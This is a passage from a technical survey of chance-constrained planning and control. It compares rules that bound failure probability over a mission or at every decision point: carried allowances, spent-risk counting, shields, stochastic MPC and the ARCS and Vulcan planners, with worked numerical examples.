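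Carrying a risk level works less well when the agent optimises conditional value at risk (the average over a worst fraction of outcomes) over the whole run. One proposed dynamic programme treats the current fraction as an extra state variable, but later work found cases where it returns the wrong policy. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace these failures to an evaluation step that can make a policy look better than it is. They also construct an MDP in which no single policy of this form is optimal for every initial fraction, a problem that doesn't arise with a bound on failure probability.

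### Mission-wide safety in predictive control

In model predictive control, the controller computes a plan over some horizon at every time step, applies the first action, measures the new state and plans again. In the stochastic version, the plan has to satisfy its constraints with a given probability.

Papers differ in what that probability covers. *Fast Stochastic Post-Fault Replanning for Launch Vehicles under Persistent Parametric Uncertainty* (2026), which recomputes a rocket's ascent after a fault, sets a permitted violation probability for each constraint separately. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) sets one for the whole prediction horizon and divides it among the constraints. If the horizon is shorter than the mission and moves along with the vehicle, a limit over the horizon does not bound the probability of failure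 over the whole mission.

Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, impose the limit on the whole mission. Getting there by limiting each step separately is costly. To guarantee 95% safety over 100 steps by adding up the risks, the controller would need 99.95% at every step. They instead let the horizon shrink towards the end of the mission and give the controller a rule for each replanning: from the state it has just measured, the new policy's probability of staying safe must be at least $\gamma_k$ times what the previous policy would still achieve. If the first policy has a safety probability of $S_0$, the whole mission is safe with probability at least

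$$S_0 \times \gamma_1 \times \gamma_2 \times \dots \times \gamma_{N-1}.$$

If every $\gamma_k$ is 1, replanning may never raise the execution risk. Smaller values let the controller raise it somewhat but require a stricter first plan. If the overall bound is 5%, the first plan has a 2% risk, and the controller replans ten times, each $\gamma_k$ can be about 0.997.

Wang and Gros's rule gives controllers the recursive feasibility they need, which means that if the planning problem has a solution now, it will have one at the next step. A common proof of this property, which *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) also uses, shifts the old plan forward by one step and appends a final action that keeps the system in a safe region. The rule needs no such region, because the old policy always qualifies. The controller doesn't need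 to store an allowance either, but it has to store the old policy and re-evaluate it by simulation from each new state.

Their numerical test shows that the method is safe but gives little information about how much performance it sacrifices. They chose $S_0 = 0.98$ and ten factors of 0.99, which guarantees a success probability of at least 88.63%. Of 100,000 simulated missions, 99.88% succeeded. The success rate exceeded the guarantee because each plan had to be safe under every disturbance in a large sample. Their formula requires about 4,800 samples for 99% safety with ten decision variables.

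Exact solutions are harder. Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, restore dynamic programming by adding a whole function to the state. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* calls this computationally challenging and adds a binary variable instead.

Wang and Gros state that the remaining safety is preserved only on average, and that bad luck can bring the vehicle to a state where it is far below the target. Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025), in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, consider this kind of assurance inadequate, arguing that a guarantee at departure against having a flat tyre is useless to a driver who has just had a puncture. They mainly criticise controllers that plan from the predicted state when the measured state is infeasible.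 Wang and Gros's controller plans from the measured state, so that criticism does not apply to it. The broader objection applies to every carried allowance, because the allowance is the risk that the original plan accepted in this situation, which may be high. Fiacchini and colleagues apply the probability limit afresh at each measured state and, where that is impossible, enlarge the permitted region as little as they can. Enlarging the region makes sense for a comfort limit on temperature but is less useful when the edge of the region is a wall.

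### Losing the allowance or revising the model

An agent that restarts mid-run and loses its risk allowance can't infer it from its position. Two survey vehicles at the same reef may have allowances of 0.05 and 0, depending on whether they crossed the previous reef. If the agent still has a log of its history and the planner's rule for dividing risk, it can recompute its allowance exactly. Otherwise, the cautious choice is to set the allowance to the lowest achievable risk, which cannot push the overall risk above the level guaranteed by the plan. Resetting it to $\Delta$ renews the bound, and a single reset can raise a 5% risk to 9.75%.

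Revising the model raises a harder problem, because the allowance depends on the old model's probabilities. Suppose the agent began with an allowance of 0.05, took a step that it believed had a risk of 0.02, and now holds 0.0306. It then learns that the step's risk was actually 0.04. Under the new model it should hold $0.01/0.96$, or about 0.0104. If the true risk was 0.07, the formula gives a negative number, which means the run had exceeded its bound before the second step, even though the vehicle is intact. Later caution cannot bring the run back within the bound.

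The branch probabilities may be wrong as well. If bad weather turns out to have a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.2, the aircraft's policy has an overall risk of

$$0.01 + 0.99 \times (0.6 \times 0.005 + 0.4 \times 0.12) = 0.0605.$$

If the correction arrives before the weather report, the planner can divide the risk allowance again. An aircraft already in bad weather can only reduce its own risk, and there is almost no risk to cut in the clear-weather branch.

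Under the new model, even the lowest achievable risk may exceed the allowance, in which case the programme has no solution. The natural fallback is to follow the safest available policy and report how far its risk exceeds the allowance. Under Wang and Gros's rule, the controller always has a policy to follow, because it can re-evaluate the old policy under the new model and require the next one to be nearly as safe. However, the guarantee for the whole mission depended on the model in use at launch, so it no longer holds after the revision. An operator who expects the model to change should decide beforehand whether the bound covers the whole run under the corrected model or only the risk from the correction onward.

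## Rules that limit the remaining risk at every decision point

An agent that carries a risk allowance follows its original plan even into a branch where the plan accepts that failure is certain. To prevent this, the operator can add a per-point bound, a limit on risk that the policy must meet at every decision point it can reach. Not all versions of this bound keep the overall failure probability within $\Delta$ when the agent replans.

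A check applied to one history at a time cannot reproduce an overall bound exactly. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves this for shields, which are filters that check each action an agent proposes and replace the unsafe ones. In the paper's example, the overall bound on failure probability is 0.5, and a run reaches one of two states with equal probability. In each state the agent can take a safe action or an unsafe one that leads to certain failure. Taking the unsafe action in only one of the states meets the bound, but taking it in both makes failure certain. A shield checks only the state that the run has reached, with no information about what the policy would have done in the other. To guarantee the bound, it has to block the unsafe action in at least one state, so it interferes with a policy that takes the unsafe action only in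 that state and is within the bound.

### The same limit everywhere

The simplest per-point bound applies the overall limit again at every history:

$$er(h,\pi) \le \Delta \quad \text{for every history } h \text{ that } \pi \text{ can reach.}$$

The rule also applies to the empty history, so a fixed policy that meets it has a prior risk of at most $\Delta$. On the survey flight, where $\Delta$ is 0.04, the rule forbids flying on in bad weather at a risk of 0.12 but permits turning back at 0.03. The prior risk falls from 0.0377 to 0.0199.

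Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study a more general rule of this kind, which limits the expected discounted future cost after every reachable history. The limit $\theta(s)$ can depend on the current state, so an operator could set a stricter limit where a robot works near people.

Because a limit at one state covers everything that follows, the agent may have to remember which states it has visited. In one of Gan and Mandal's examples, a run begins in one of two states, and both lead to a third state where the only rewarding action has a cost of 1. The limit is 0 at the first starting state and 1 at the second. The best policy takes the rewarding action only if the run began in the second state. A policy that depends only on the current state can never take it.

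*Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* states the rule with a separate limit for each depth in the tree of possible futures, and notes that nobody has settled how to choose those limits. Much current work still limits risk only from the start, including *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which states safety as a single probability over the entire horizon, and the work of Lu and Yi.

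Using the same limit everywhere does not protect an agent that replans. The survey vehicle with ten reefs is lost in 40% of runs, even though each of its plans has a risk of at most 5% at every point. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) gives an example in which the agent keeps returning to the same place. Two cells lie between a failure state on the left and a goal on the right. The agent wants to end the run quickly, and its failure probability must not exceed 0.85. From the left cell, heading left fails immediately with probability 0.7 and otherwise takes the agent to the right cell, from which it slips back to the left cell with probability 0.7.

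A policy of heading left once and right on any later visit fails with probability 0.82, so the rule permits it. But an agent that slips back and replans has the same reason to head left again, and if it always does so, it fails with probability 0.89. Lee and colleagues present this as a problem for learning algorithms, which can switch between the two policies forever. The same calculation shows that it isn't enough for a replanner to check only the risk ahead.

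### Counting the risk already taken

A stricter rule adds the spent risk, which is the sum of the failure probabilities that the agent has accepted so far:

$$\text{spent}(h) + er(h,\pi) \le \Delta.$$

Suppose $\Delta$ is 0.05 and the agent survives a step with a risk of 0.02. If the same limit applied at every decision point, the agent could still take a risk of 0.05. This rule subtracts the 0.02 already taken and leaves 0.03, slightly less than the 0.0306 that the survival update leaves. The difference matters more when risks are large. With a bound of 0.5 and a first step with a risk of 0.3, subtraction leaves 0.2 and the survival update leaves 0.29.

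A risk that an agent has already survived still counts toward $\Delta$, because $\Delta$ limits the share of all runs that fail, including those that failed earlier. Suppose $\Delta$ is 5% and 100 vehicles each take a 2% risk. Two are lost on average, so the other 98 can lose only three more between them before the total reaches five. If each survivor started again with a fresh 5% limit and used all of it, they would lose 4.9 more on average, for a total of 6.9.

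Unlike the previous rule, this one still limits the overall failure probability to $\Delta$ when the agent replans. Each step adds its own risk, multiplied by the probability of reaching it, to the overall failure probability. The overall failure probability is therefore the average, over all runs, of the total risk the agent accepts during a run. If every new plan keeps the sum of the risk already accepted and the risk remaining within $\Delta$, the agent can't accept more than $\Delta$ in any run, so the average can't exceed $\Delta$. This is true however often the agent changes its plan, provided it always finds a permitted one and its model is accurate.

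Axelrod and colleagues call their version absolute safety. Let $p_\tau$ be the rate at which the robot runs a risk of collision at time $\tau$, as assessed with the information it has then. A policy is absolutely safe if, at every time $t$,

$$\int_0^t p_\tau \, d\tau + \int_t^\infty \mathbb{E}[p_\tau \mid \pi]\, d\tau \le \varepsilon.$$

The robot keeps a running total for the first term and adds an upper bound on the collision risk of its remaining path. In the three-obstacle example, the robot has already taken on a risk of 0.2 when it considers a new path with a risk of 0.3. The sum is 0.5, which exceeds the limit of 0.3, so the robot has to reject the new path.

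Ho and colleagues have the same idea for expected costs when the state is hidden. Their recursive constraint is

$$W(h_t) + \gamma^t V_C^\pi(b_t) \le \hat{c},$$

where $W(h_t)$ is the expected cost so far, $V_C^\pi(b_t)$ is the expected cost from the current belief onward, and $\hat{c}$ is the limit set at the start. If $C(b_t,a_t)$ is the expected cost of the current step, the remaining limit $d$ follows

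$$d(h_0) = \hat{c}, \qquad d(h_{t+1}) = \frac{d(h_t) - C(b_t,a_t)}{\gamma}.$$

With no discounting and a cost of 1 for failure, this is the subtraction above. In the cave, the rule forbids the plan to take tunnel A after either reading, because the expected damage after "rocky" is 8 units, which exceeds the limit of 5.

Ho and colleagues also let the designer choose how far ahead the rule applies. They call a policy $k$-admissible if it meets the constraint at every history in its first $k$ steps. With $k = 1$ the constraint applies only at the start, as in the ordinary version, and with $k = \infty$ it applies at every reachable history.

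On the survey flight, the first leg uses 0.01 of the allowed failure probability, which leaves 0.03. Turning back in bad weather uses all of the remaining 0.03. The rule's drawback is that half of the overall bound goes unused. In clear weather the aircraft needs only 0.005 of its 0.03, but it cannot transfer the rest to the bad-weather branch, as it could with a carried allowance.

The fit in bad weather is also fragile. If the first leg had a risk of 0.011, the aircraft would have no permitted action there, even though its overall risk would be only about half of the bound. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) avoids this difficulty by tying the new limit to the lowest cost that the agent can achieve from its new state. For failure probabilities without discounting, its update is

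$$\Delta_{s'} = er_{\min}(s') + \big(\Delta_s - er_{\min}(s,a)\big),$$

where $er_{\min}(s,a)$ is the risk of taking action $a$ and then acting as safely as possible. The bracket is the slack, the amount by which the limit exceeds what the agent needs. At launch the slack is $0.04 - 0.0199 = 0.0201$, so the limit becomes 0.0251 in clear weather and 0.0501 in bad weather. If the aircraft used both limits in full, its overall risk would be

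$$0.01 + 0.99 \times (0.8 \times 0.0251 + 0.2 \times 0.0501) = 0.0398.$$

Under this rule, bad luck raises the limit, but taking more risk than necessary uses up slack. The rule therefore restricts avoidable risk and leaves the agent room to deal with unavoidable risk, though it still forbids flying on at a risk of 0.12.

Heck and colleagues' "optimistic" shield also tracks the risk that an agent takes beyond the best case, but it assumes that the policy behaves as safely as possible in every branch the run did not enter. If the policy also takes extra risk in those branches, the overall risk can exceed the bound, so the shield gives only a limited guarantee of safety.

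### Limits on single steps

Some recent methods limit the failure probability of each step instead of the whole remaining risk. *DiffCVaR* (2026), a method for robots that adjust how cautious they are, uses the following fact. If each of $K$ steps fails with probability at most

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^{1/K},$$

given survival so far, the whole run fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Replanning cannot break the guarantee, because the limit on a step does not depend on any plan.

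Equal limits suit problems in which the danger is spread evenly. On the two-leg survey flight, each leg would get a limit of 0.0202. The first leg meets this limit, but in bad weather even the safest action, turning back, has a risk of 0.03, so the rule forbids it. Limits of 0.01 and 0.03 would permit it. *RECREG* (2026) allows such uneven limits and proves that the whole-run risk stays within $\varepsilon$ if they sum to at most $\varepsilon$, provided that a fallback policy is safe enough from the start. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also resets the limit on each action's cost during the run, based on the remaining budget and time.

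A limit on the risk of a single step can allow a step that leads to greater risk later. A drone may enter a narrow canyon at almost no immediate risk and find that every way out carries more risk than the limit allows. A limit on execution risk also covers the way out, so it would have kept the drone from entering.

### Safety under every sequence of observations

Axelrod and colleagues also define a weaker condition, which they call policy safety. Whatever sequence of observations $O$ the robot receives, its probability of a collision at any time has to satisfy

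$$P(\text{collision} \mid \pi, O) \le \varepsilon.$$

The condition rules out the coin-flipping robot, whose risk is $1.5\varepsilon$ after the coin lands heads. It applies to the robot's whole lifetime, so a replanner cannot satisfy it by accounting only for future risk.

The two conditions treat future information differently. Absolute safety requires the robot to always have a designated trajectory that is safe given what it knows at that moment. Policy safety lets the robot put off choosing a trajectory if it is certain to learn what it needs in time.

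Suppose bad weather on the survey flight had a probability of 0.4. Flying the second leg without a weather report would then carry a risk of $0.6 \times 0.005 + 0.4 \times 0.12 = 0.051$. An aircraft that is sure to get the report can satisfy policy safety by waiting for it and turning back if the weather is bad. For absolute safety, it also needs a plan that works without the report and has a risk of at most 0.03. Turning back whatever the weather would meet this requirement if doing so is safe enough in all conditions.

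Axelrod and colleagues prove that absolute safety implies policy safety. To show when the converse holds, they introduce an information adversary, who knows the policy, sees each observation when the robot does, and can cut off the robot's observations at any time. A policy that is policy-safe against this adversary is also absolutely safe. The adversary reasonably represents a radio link or sensor that may fail at the worst time. They add that policy safety is easier to interpret, but that they know of no efficient way to verify it, whereas a robot can check absolute safety while it operates.

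### Limits on every run

Haviv's proposal to limit every individual run has a precedent in Ross and Varadarajan's *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, which requires the average cost per step to stay below a set value with probability one. This is milder than it sounds for runs that go on forever, because luck can even out within a single run. An agent that faces an independent 10% chance of a bad state at every step will spend close to 10% of its time in bad states in almost every run.

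Ross and Varadarajan show that when the agent can get from any state to any other, some policy that uses only the current state is nearly optimal under their constraint. Such a policy may not exist when the limit is on the *expected* average cost. But a vehicle that has been lost cannot return to any other state, and a short mission ends before good and bad luck can average out. On the survey flight, a limit that had to hold on every run would forbid take-off, because the first leg already has a 1% risk.

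Hidden states make the rule even stricter. Suppose the rover in the cave takes five independent sensor readings of tunnel A, and all of them are "not rocky". The probability of rocks is then about 0.1%, and the expected damage is about 0.01 units. But if the tunnel is rocky, the run would do 10 units of damage, twice the limit. A rule that applies to every possible run therefore keeps the rover out of A however many good readings it gets. Ho and colleagues reject worst-case constraints for this reason. Their rule limits expected damage after every history, so it allows for damage that comes from not knowing the true state.

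Recent papers on learning agents often call a worst-case rule a "state-wise constraint". For example, *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires $h(x_t) \le 0$ at every step, where $h$ defines the safe region, and assumes that each action has a known, certain effect. Gan and Mandal describe a related model by McMahan and Zhu (2024), the anytime-constrained MDP, in which the accumulated cost may never exceed the budget. Both rules limit what actually happens to the agent. Counting spent risk also limits every run, but the limit is on the risk the agent accepts, so an unlucky failure does not break it.

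### Limits that hold with a set confidence

A further option is to let a small share of runs break the limit. In *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, the rule is

$$P\big(\phi(b_t) \ge \delta \text{ at every step } t \,\big|\, \pi\big) \ge 1 - \epsilon,$$

where $\phi(b_t)$ is the probability, under the belief $b_t$, that the agent is in a safe state. The number $\delta$ says how safe each belief has to be, and $\epsilon$ says how often a sequence of beliefs may fall short.

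The paper illustrates the rule with an action followed by one of three equally likely observations, after which the agent is safe with probability 0.1, 1 and 1 respectively. The average is 0.7, so an ordinary constraint at 0.7 allows the action. The new rule with $\delta = 0.7$ and $\epsilon = 0$ forbids it because the probability of safety after the first observation is below 0.7. With $\epsilon$ at one third or more, the rule would allow it.

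This rule limits only the probability of being unsafe at the current moment, so small risks can add up over a run, as they did at the ten reefs. The paper presents this as an advantage because a limit on whole trajectories becomes harder to meet as the horizon grows. But it is a serious shortcoming for an operator who has to keep the overall risk within 5%.

The rule also reduces to the overall bound when failure is visible. The belief is then certain and $\phi$ is always 0 or 1, so the rule requires only that the agent avoid failure throughout the run with probability $1-\epsilon$. With $\epsilon$ at 0.04, the survey aircraft could fly on in bad weather as before.

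The paper allows $\phi$ to be any function of the belief, so $\phi$ could be the execution risk, with the requirement that it stay within some level $c$ at every decision point in at least $1-\epsilon$ of runs. The policy of flying on in bad weather exceeds a limit of $c = 0.05$ on 19.8% of flights, so it would satisfy this rule only if $\epsilon$ were at least 0.198. An operator who adds the rule to an overall bound should choose $\epsilon$ well below $\Delta/c$, which is 0.8 here, because by Ville's inequality every policy within the overall bound already satisfies the rule at $\epsilon = \Delta/c$.

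The table compares the limits that the main rules place on risk. The last column assumes an accurate model and an agent that always finds a permitted action.

| Rule | Limit after surviving a step ($\Delta = 0.05$, $r = 0.02$) | Limit in bad weather on the survey flight ($\Delta = 0.04$) | Overall bound survives replanning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried allowance only | 0.0306 on average over branches | Up to 0.13, as the plan assigns | Yes |
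| Same limit everywhere | 0.05 | 0.04 | No |
| Spent risk counted | 0.03 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Lowest achievable risk plus slack | 0.03, adjusted for good or bad news | 0.05 | Yes |
| Equal limit on each step | Depends on the number of steps | 0.02 | Yes |
| No failure in any run | 0 | 0 | Yes |

### Before or after the coin flip

A rule that limits the remaining risk at every decision point must specify when to check that risk, because if the policy randomises, the check can come before or after the random draw.

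Gan and Mandal's rule applies before the agent draws its action, so it limits an average over the possible actions. With a limit of 5 throughout the cave, a rover that has read "rocky" could enter tunnel A with probability $5/8$ and the rock-free tunnel B otherwise. Its expected damage would be $5/8 \times 8 = 5$, which meets the limit, but five out of eight such rovers would enter A and face an expected damage of 8. Likewise, the survey aircraft could fly on in bad weather one time in nine, because $0.03 + 0.09/9 = 0.04$.

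Ho and colleagues' rule closes this loophole because it counts the action the rover actually takes. After entering A, the rover has used 8, which is over the limit, so the policy breaks the rule at the next history. They use this to prove that every action in a random mix must be admissible by itself. The agent can therefore always choose the most rewarding action in the mix, so it never needs to randomise.

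Heck and colleagues instead record the coin's probabilities as part of the history. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a risky and a harmless action and later faces another risky choice. If the agent gave the first risky action any chance, the shield requires the safe action later, even if the coin selected the harmless action the first time, because the other outcome may already have used up the bound. If an operator wants no action to exceed the limit, a simpler rule is to apply it separately to each action with positive probability.

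### Before or after a revealing observation

The timing of the check also matters when an observation says something about the past. Suppose an underwater vehicle takes a 2% risk of entering a protected zone. It then gets an alarm from a sensor that sounds 99% of the time inside the zone and 1% of the time outside. The probability that the vehicle has entered the zone is now

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.99}{0.02 \times 0.99 + 0.98 \times 0.01} \approx 0.67.$$

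The vehicle was well within a 5% limit before the alarm, but afterward no action can bring the probability of a past intrusion back below 5%.

Under the rules that count spent risk, the count does not change after the alarm. Ho and colleagues evaluate the cost of each step under the belief the agent held when it acted, so the vehicle has still spent 0.02 and has 0.03 left. If the sensor gives no alarm, the vehicle has almost certainly avoided the zone, but the 0.02 still counts as spent.

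Policy safety, read literally, covers every sequence of observations, including the alarm. The vehicle could therefore be absolutely safe without being policy-safe, contrary to the theorem of Axelrod and colleagues. Their proof assumes that the risks the robot counted earlier add up to the probability that it has already collided, given everything it has observed since. This assumption fails when a later observation reveals a collision. The theorem is safer to use for sensors that provide information only about obstacles still ahead.

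Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, check the belief both before and after each observation, and allow no exceptions ($\epsilon = 0$). The belief before an observation is the average of the beliefs that may follow it, so if all of those are safe enough, it is too. The earlier check would therefore be redundant if the planner could check the belief after every possible observation. But a planner simulates only a few observations and may miss one that leads to an unsafe belief. Because the earlier belief averages over all possible observations, checking it catches some dangerous actions that the simulated observations do not reveal.

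They also point out that a rule without exceptions may be impossible to meet unless the robot's starting belief and motion errors are bounded. If an error can be arbitrarily large, some very unlikely sensor reading can always make a collision seem probable.

A rule for guiding the agent's choices should probably leave out the probability of a past failure, since no action can change it. But an operator deciding whether to recall the vehicle and inspect the damage needs the 67% figure.

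## Finding a policy that keeps such a rule, and what it costs

A per-point bound requires a policy to meet a condition at every history it can reach, instead of just one at the start. But it makes planning easier in one respect. Under an overall bound, the planner can't decide what to do in one branch without knowing how much risk the policy takes in the others. A rule that counts the risk taken so far removes this dependence, because the limit in each branch follows from what the agent has already done.

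### Why dynamic programming works again

An agent under the recursive constraint of Ho and colleagues never needs to randomise, so the planner can search only deterministic policies. Under an overall bound, limiting the search to deterministic policies can lower the reward, as it does in the lottery, and also makes the computation harder. Ayton and Williams note that finding the best randomised policy in a constrained MDP takes polynomial time, while finding the best deterministic one is NP-complete, so every known method for the latter can take exponential time.

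The recursive constraint also restores Bellman's principle, as a carried allowance does, once the planner adds a number to the state. If $b$ is the belief and $d$ is the remaining cost limit, the best reward satisfies

$$V(b,d) = \max_a \Big[ R(b,a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\; V\Big(b_o,\ \frac{d - C(b,a)}{\gamma}\Big) \Big],$$

where the value is $-\infty$ if no policy can keep to $d$.

The new limit is the same for every observation $o$, so the planner doesn't have to divide an allowance among the branches. That division takes the most computation in Chow and Pavone's programme.

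Ho and colleagues prove that repeated backups converge to the best reward if the planner's initial values correctly mark the pairs from which no policy can keep the rule. So the planner has to identify those pairs before it optimizes reward.

### How ARCS searches

Ho and colleagues' algorithm, ARCS, follows this order. It grows a tree of histories from the starting belief. Each node stores a belief, a remaining limit, and upper and lower bounds on the reward and cost still to come.

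1. **Lowest-cost policy.** ARCS first computes a policy that comes close to minimising expected cost and ignores reward. This policy takes over wherever the tree ends, so it supplies a guaranteed reward and a ceiling on cost for each new node.
2. **Sampling.** ARCS extends the tree along one path at a time. Half the time it follows the most promising action and the observation that contributes most to the uncertainty at the root. Otherwise it picks both at random.
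3. **Backup.** Working back to the root, it updates each node on the path. It considers only actions whose cost ceiling fits the remaining limit, and keeps the one with the highest guaranteed reward. If no action fits, it records the cheapest one and marks the node as breaking the rule.
4. **Pruning.** ARCS removes a node if even the lowest possible cost exceeds the limit there. It removes an action if any observation could lead from it to a removed node, or if another action that keeps the rule is certain to earn more.
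5. **Stopping.** ARCS stops when it has a policy that keeps the rule forever and whose guaranteed reward is within a chosen $\epsilon$ of the upper bound.

If ARCS stops, its policy keeps the rule and is within $\epsilon$ of optimal, but it may never stop. The tree is finite and the rule has no end date, so ARCS needs a test for what happens beyond the last nodes. It accepts a last node if the lowest-cost policy has no further cost from there, or if the limit could absorb that policy's worst single-step cost $C_{\max}$ at every later step:

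$$\frac{C_{\max}}{1-\gamma} \le d.$$

Suppose that $\gamma = 0.95$ and that a rover's lowest-cost policy costs 0.05 per step where it is now, but 0.1 per step in some other belief. If the rover stays put, its total discounted cost is $0.05/0.05 = 1$, so it keeps a limit of 1. After each step, the remaining limit is $(1-0.05)/0.95$, which is 1 again. But the test requires a limit of $0.1/0.05 = 2$. However deep ARCS searches, the last node looks the same, and the search can vouch for only 13 further steps. (In practice it vouches for fewer, because it replaces $C_{\max}$ with a larger number that is easier to compute.)

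A mission with a fixed end avoids this problem, since nothing can add to the cost afterwards. An operator who stops ARCS early gets the best policy found so far and the number of steps for which that policy is guaranteed to keep the rule.

### Checking one history at a time

Vulcan, the planner that Ayton and Williams designed for the Europa vehicle, starts from an ordinary overall bound. To avoid weighing branches against each other, it checks each complete history separately. Let $r_i$ be the failure probability of the action at step $i$, and let $q$ be the product of all the factors $(1-r_i)$ along a history without a failure. Vulcan accepts the history if

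$$\frac{1-q}{q} \le \Delta.$$

Ayton and Williams prove that the average of the left-hand side over all runs, counting failed runs as 0, equals the prior risk. So if the left-hand side is at most $\Delta$ for every history, the prior risk is also at most $\Delta$. When the left-hand side exceeds $\Delta$ for some history, Vulcan deletes that history's last action. If that leaves no action at a decision point, it also deletes the action that led there.

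On the survey flight, the left-hand side is 0.015 in clear weather. In bad weather it is 0.148 if the aircraft flies on and 0.0413 if it turns back. Under a bound of 0.04, Vulcan would therefore delete both options in bad weather, then delete the take-off, and report that the problem has no solution. But the prior risk is 0.0199 if the aircraft turns back in bad weather, which is within the bound, so passing the check at every history is sufficient but not necessary for meeting the overall bound.

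In return, the check secures more than the overall bound. It follows from Ayton and Williams's proof that if the steps so far had a combined survival probability of $q_t$, the execution risk of an accepted policy is at most

$$(1+\Delta)\,q_t - 1.$$

At the start, $q_t$ is 1, so this equals $\Delta$. After the first leg of the flight it is $1.04 \times 0.99 - 1 = 0.0296$, slightly below the 0.03 that remains under the rule that subtracts the risk already taken. So with a constant $\Delta$, Vulcan's check is itself a per-point bound.

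This no longer holds for the more general bounds that Vulcan accepts. Ayton and Williams let the permitted risk rise with the expected reward, so a vehicle may pass close to an obstacle if the samples there are good enough. The overall risk stays within the limit set by the policy's expected reward, but the execution risk in a promising branch has no fixed limit.

The guarantee also covers only the histories that Vulcan has explored. When Ayton and Williams gave it little search time, the policies it returned sometimes had higher expected reward than those from longer searches, because it had not yet found the unlikely histories that broke the rule.

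Vulcan is fast because it needs to visit each history only once. With two actions, two outcomes per action and ten steps, there are about a million histories but more than $2^{512}$ deterministic policies. In a simulated exploration task with about $3.5 \times 10^{13}$ histories, Vulcan used sampling to find a policy in three minutes.

### When no permitted action is left

Bad luck can take an agent to a point where the lowest achievable risk exceeds the limit. Suppose the survey flight has a bound of $\Delta = 0.035$ and the rule subtracts the risk already taken. After the first leg, 0.025 remains. In bad weather even turning back has a risk of 0.03, so the rule permits no action there.

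The planner can respond in three ways. In the table, the aircraft may also stay on the ground at no risk, and the last column gives the expected number of survey legs completed.

| Response | Behaviour | Limit in bad weather | Prior risk | Expected legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the safest action | Takes off, turns back in bad weather | 0.025, exceeded by 0.005 | 0.0199 | 1.78 |
| Relax the limit to the lowest achievable | Takes off, turns back in bad weather | 0.03 | 0.0199 | 1.78 |
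| Forbid the earlier action | Stays on the ground | Never applies | 0 | 0 |

Lee and colleagues build the first response into their definition of an optimal policy, in which an agent with no safe action takes the least unsafe one. The second response leads to the same action here, but the two can differ later in the run. Suppose turning back takes two steps, and the weather clears after the first, which has a risk of 0.01. An aircraft with the relaxed limit has 0.02 of allowed risk left, while one that kept the old limit has 0.015. If the safest way home now has a risk of 0.005, the aircraft with the relaxed limit can take 0.015 of avoidable risk and the other only 0.01.

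Either response can break the overall bound. An aircraft that used its full limit in clear weather and turned back in bad weather would have a prior risk of

$$0.01 + 0.99 \times (0.8 \times 0.025 + 0.2 \times 0.03) = 0.0357,$$

which is above 0.035. The survey aircraft stays well below the bound only because it needs so little risk in clear weather. An operator who allows exceptions should therefore compute the prior risk of the whole policy with the exceptions included.

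ARCS and Vulcan both keep the rule without exceptions by forbidding the earlier action. The drawback is that they forbid it however unlikely the bad branch is. The aircraft would stay on the ground even if it met bad weather only once in a million flights, and if it had to take off, the planner would find no policy.

A tree search that forbids actions also has to correct its value estimates. Such searches often estimate the value of a decision point by averaging the rewards of the actions tried there, so an action the robot will never take can still raise the estimate. Zhitnikov and Indelman delete each dangerous action when the search finds it and remove its contribution from every average higher up the tree. They contrast this with methods that adjust a penalty, which satisfy the constraint only once the search has converged. They also say that ARCS requires bounded rewards and, as published,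 works only in discrete spaces.

#### Relaxing a learned limit

Moss and colleagues take the second response further in ConstrainedZero, which trains a neural network to estimate the failure probability from each belief. During the search, every belief has its own limit, which starts at the target. The limit rises when the search examines an action whose estimated risk exceeds it, and falls when the estimate is lower. With a target of 1%, each rise is 99 times as large as each fall. The limit never drops below the lowest estimate among the available actions, so at least one action always qualifies. But it can rise above that estimate, and the agent may then choose a riskier action than necessary.

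Moss and colleagues compared this with a version that kept the limit fixed, using 100 episodes for each:

| Problem | Target | Failure rate and return, relaxed limit | Failure rate and return, fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation benchmark | 0.01 | 0.01, 13.07 | 0.66, 27.47 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.01 | 0.00, −0.74 | 0.03, −1.00 |
| Underground CO₂ storage | 0.05 | 0.05, 2.62 | 0.69, 6.18 |

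The fixed limit led to far more failures in two of the three problems. Moss and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a fixed limit does not account for how the agent's actions turn out. Whatever the cause, a strict limit on estimated risk need not produce a low true risk. Zhitnikov and Indelman raise the related objection that nobody knows how far off the network's estimates will be when the real world differs from the simulator used to train it.

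### The price of levelling risk

Suppose a per-point bound in the lottery limits the risk of bankruptcy to 0.3 both after a win and after a loss. Squandering has a risk of 1 after a win and 0.4 after a loss, so an agent that doesn't randomise has to save in both cases. It then earns 12, which is 14% less than the 14 it could earn under an overall bound of 0.3, but its risk of bankruptcy after a win falls from 1 to 0.05.

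If the agent may randomise and the limit applies before the coin lands, it can squander after a win with probability $0.25/0.95$, or about 0.26, and after a loss with probability 0.5. It then earns

$$0.1 \times (30 + 0.26 \times 20) + 0.9 \times (10 + 0.5 \times 10) \approx 17.03,$$

compared with 17.75 under the overall bound, a loss of only 4%. If the limit applies to each action after the coin lands, neither kind of squandering qualifies and the reward is 12 again.

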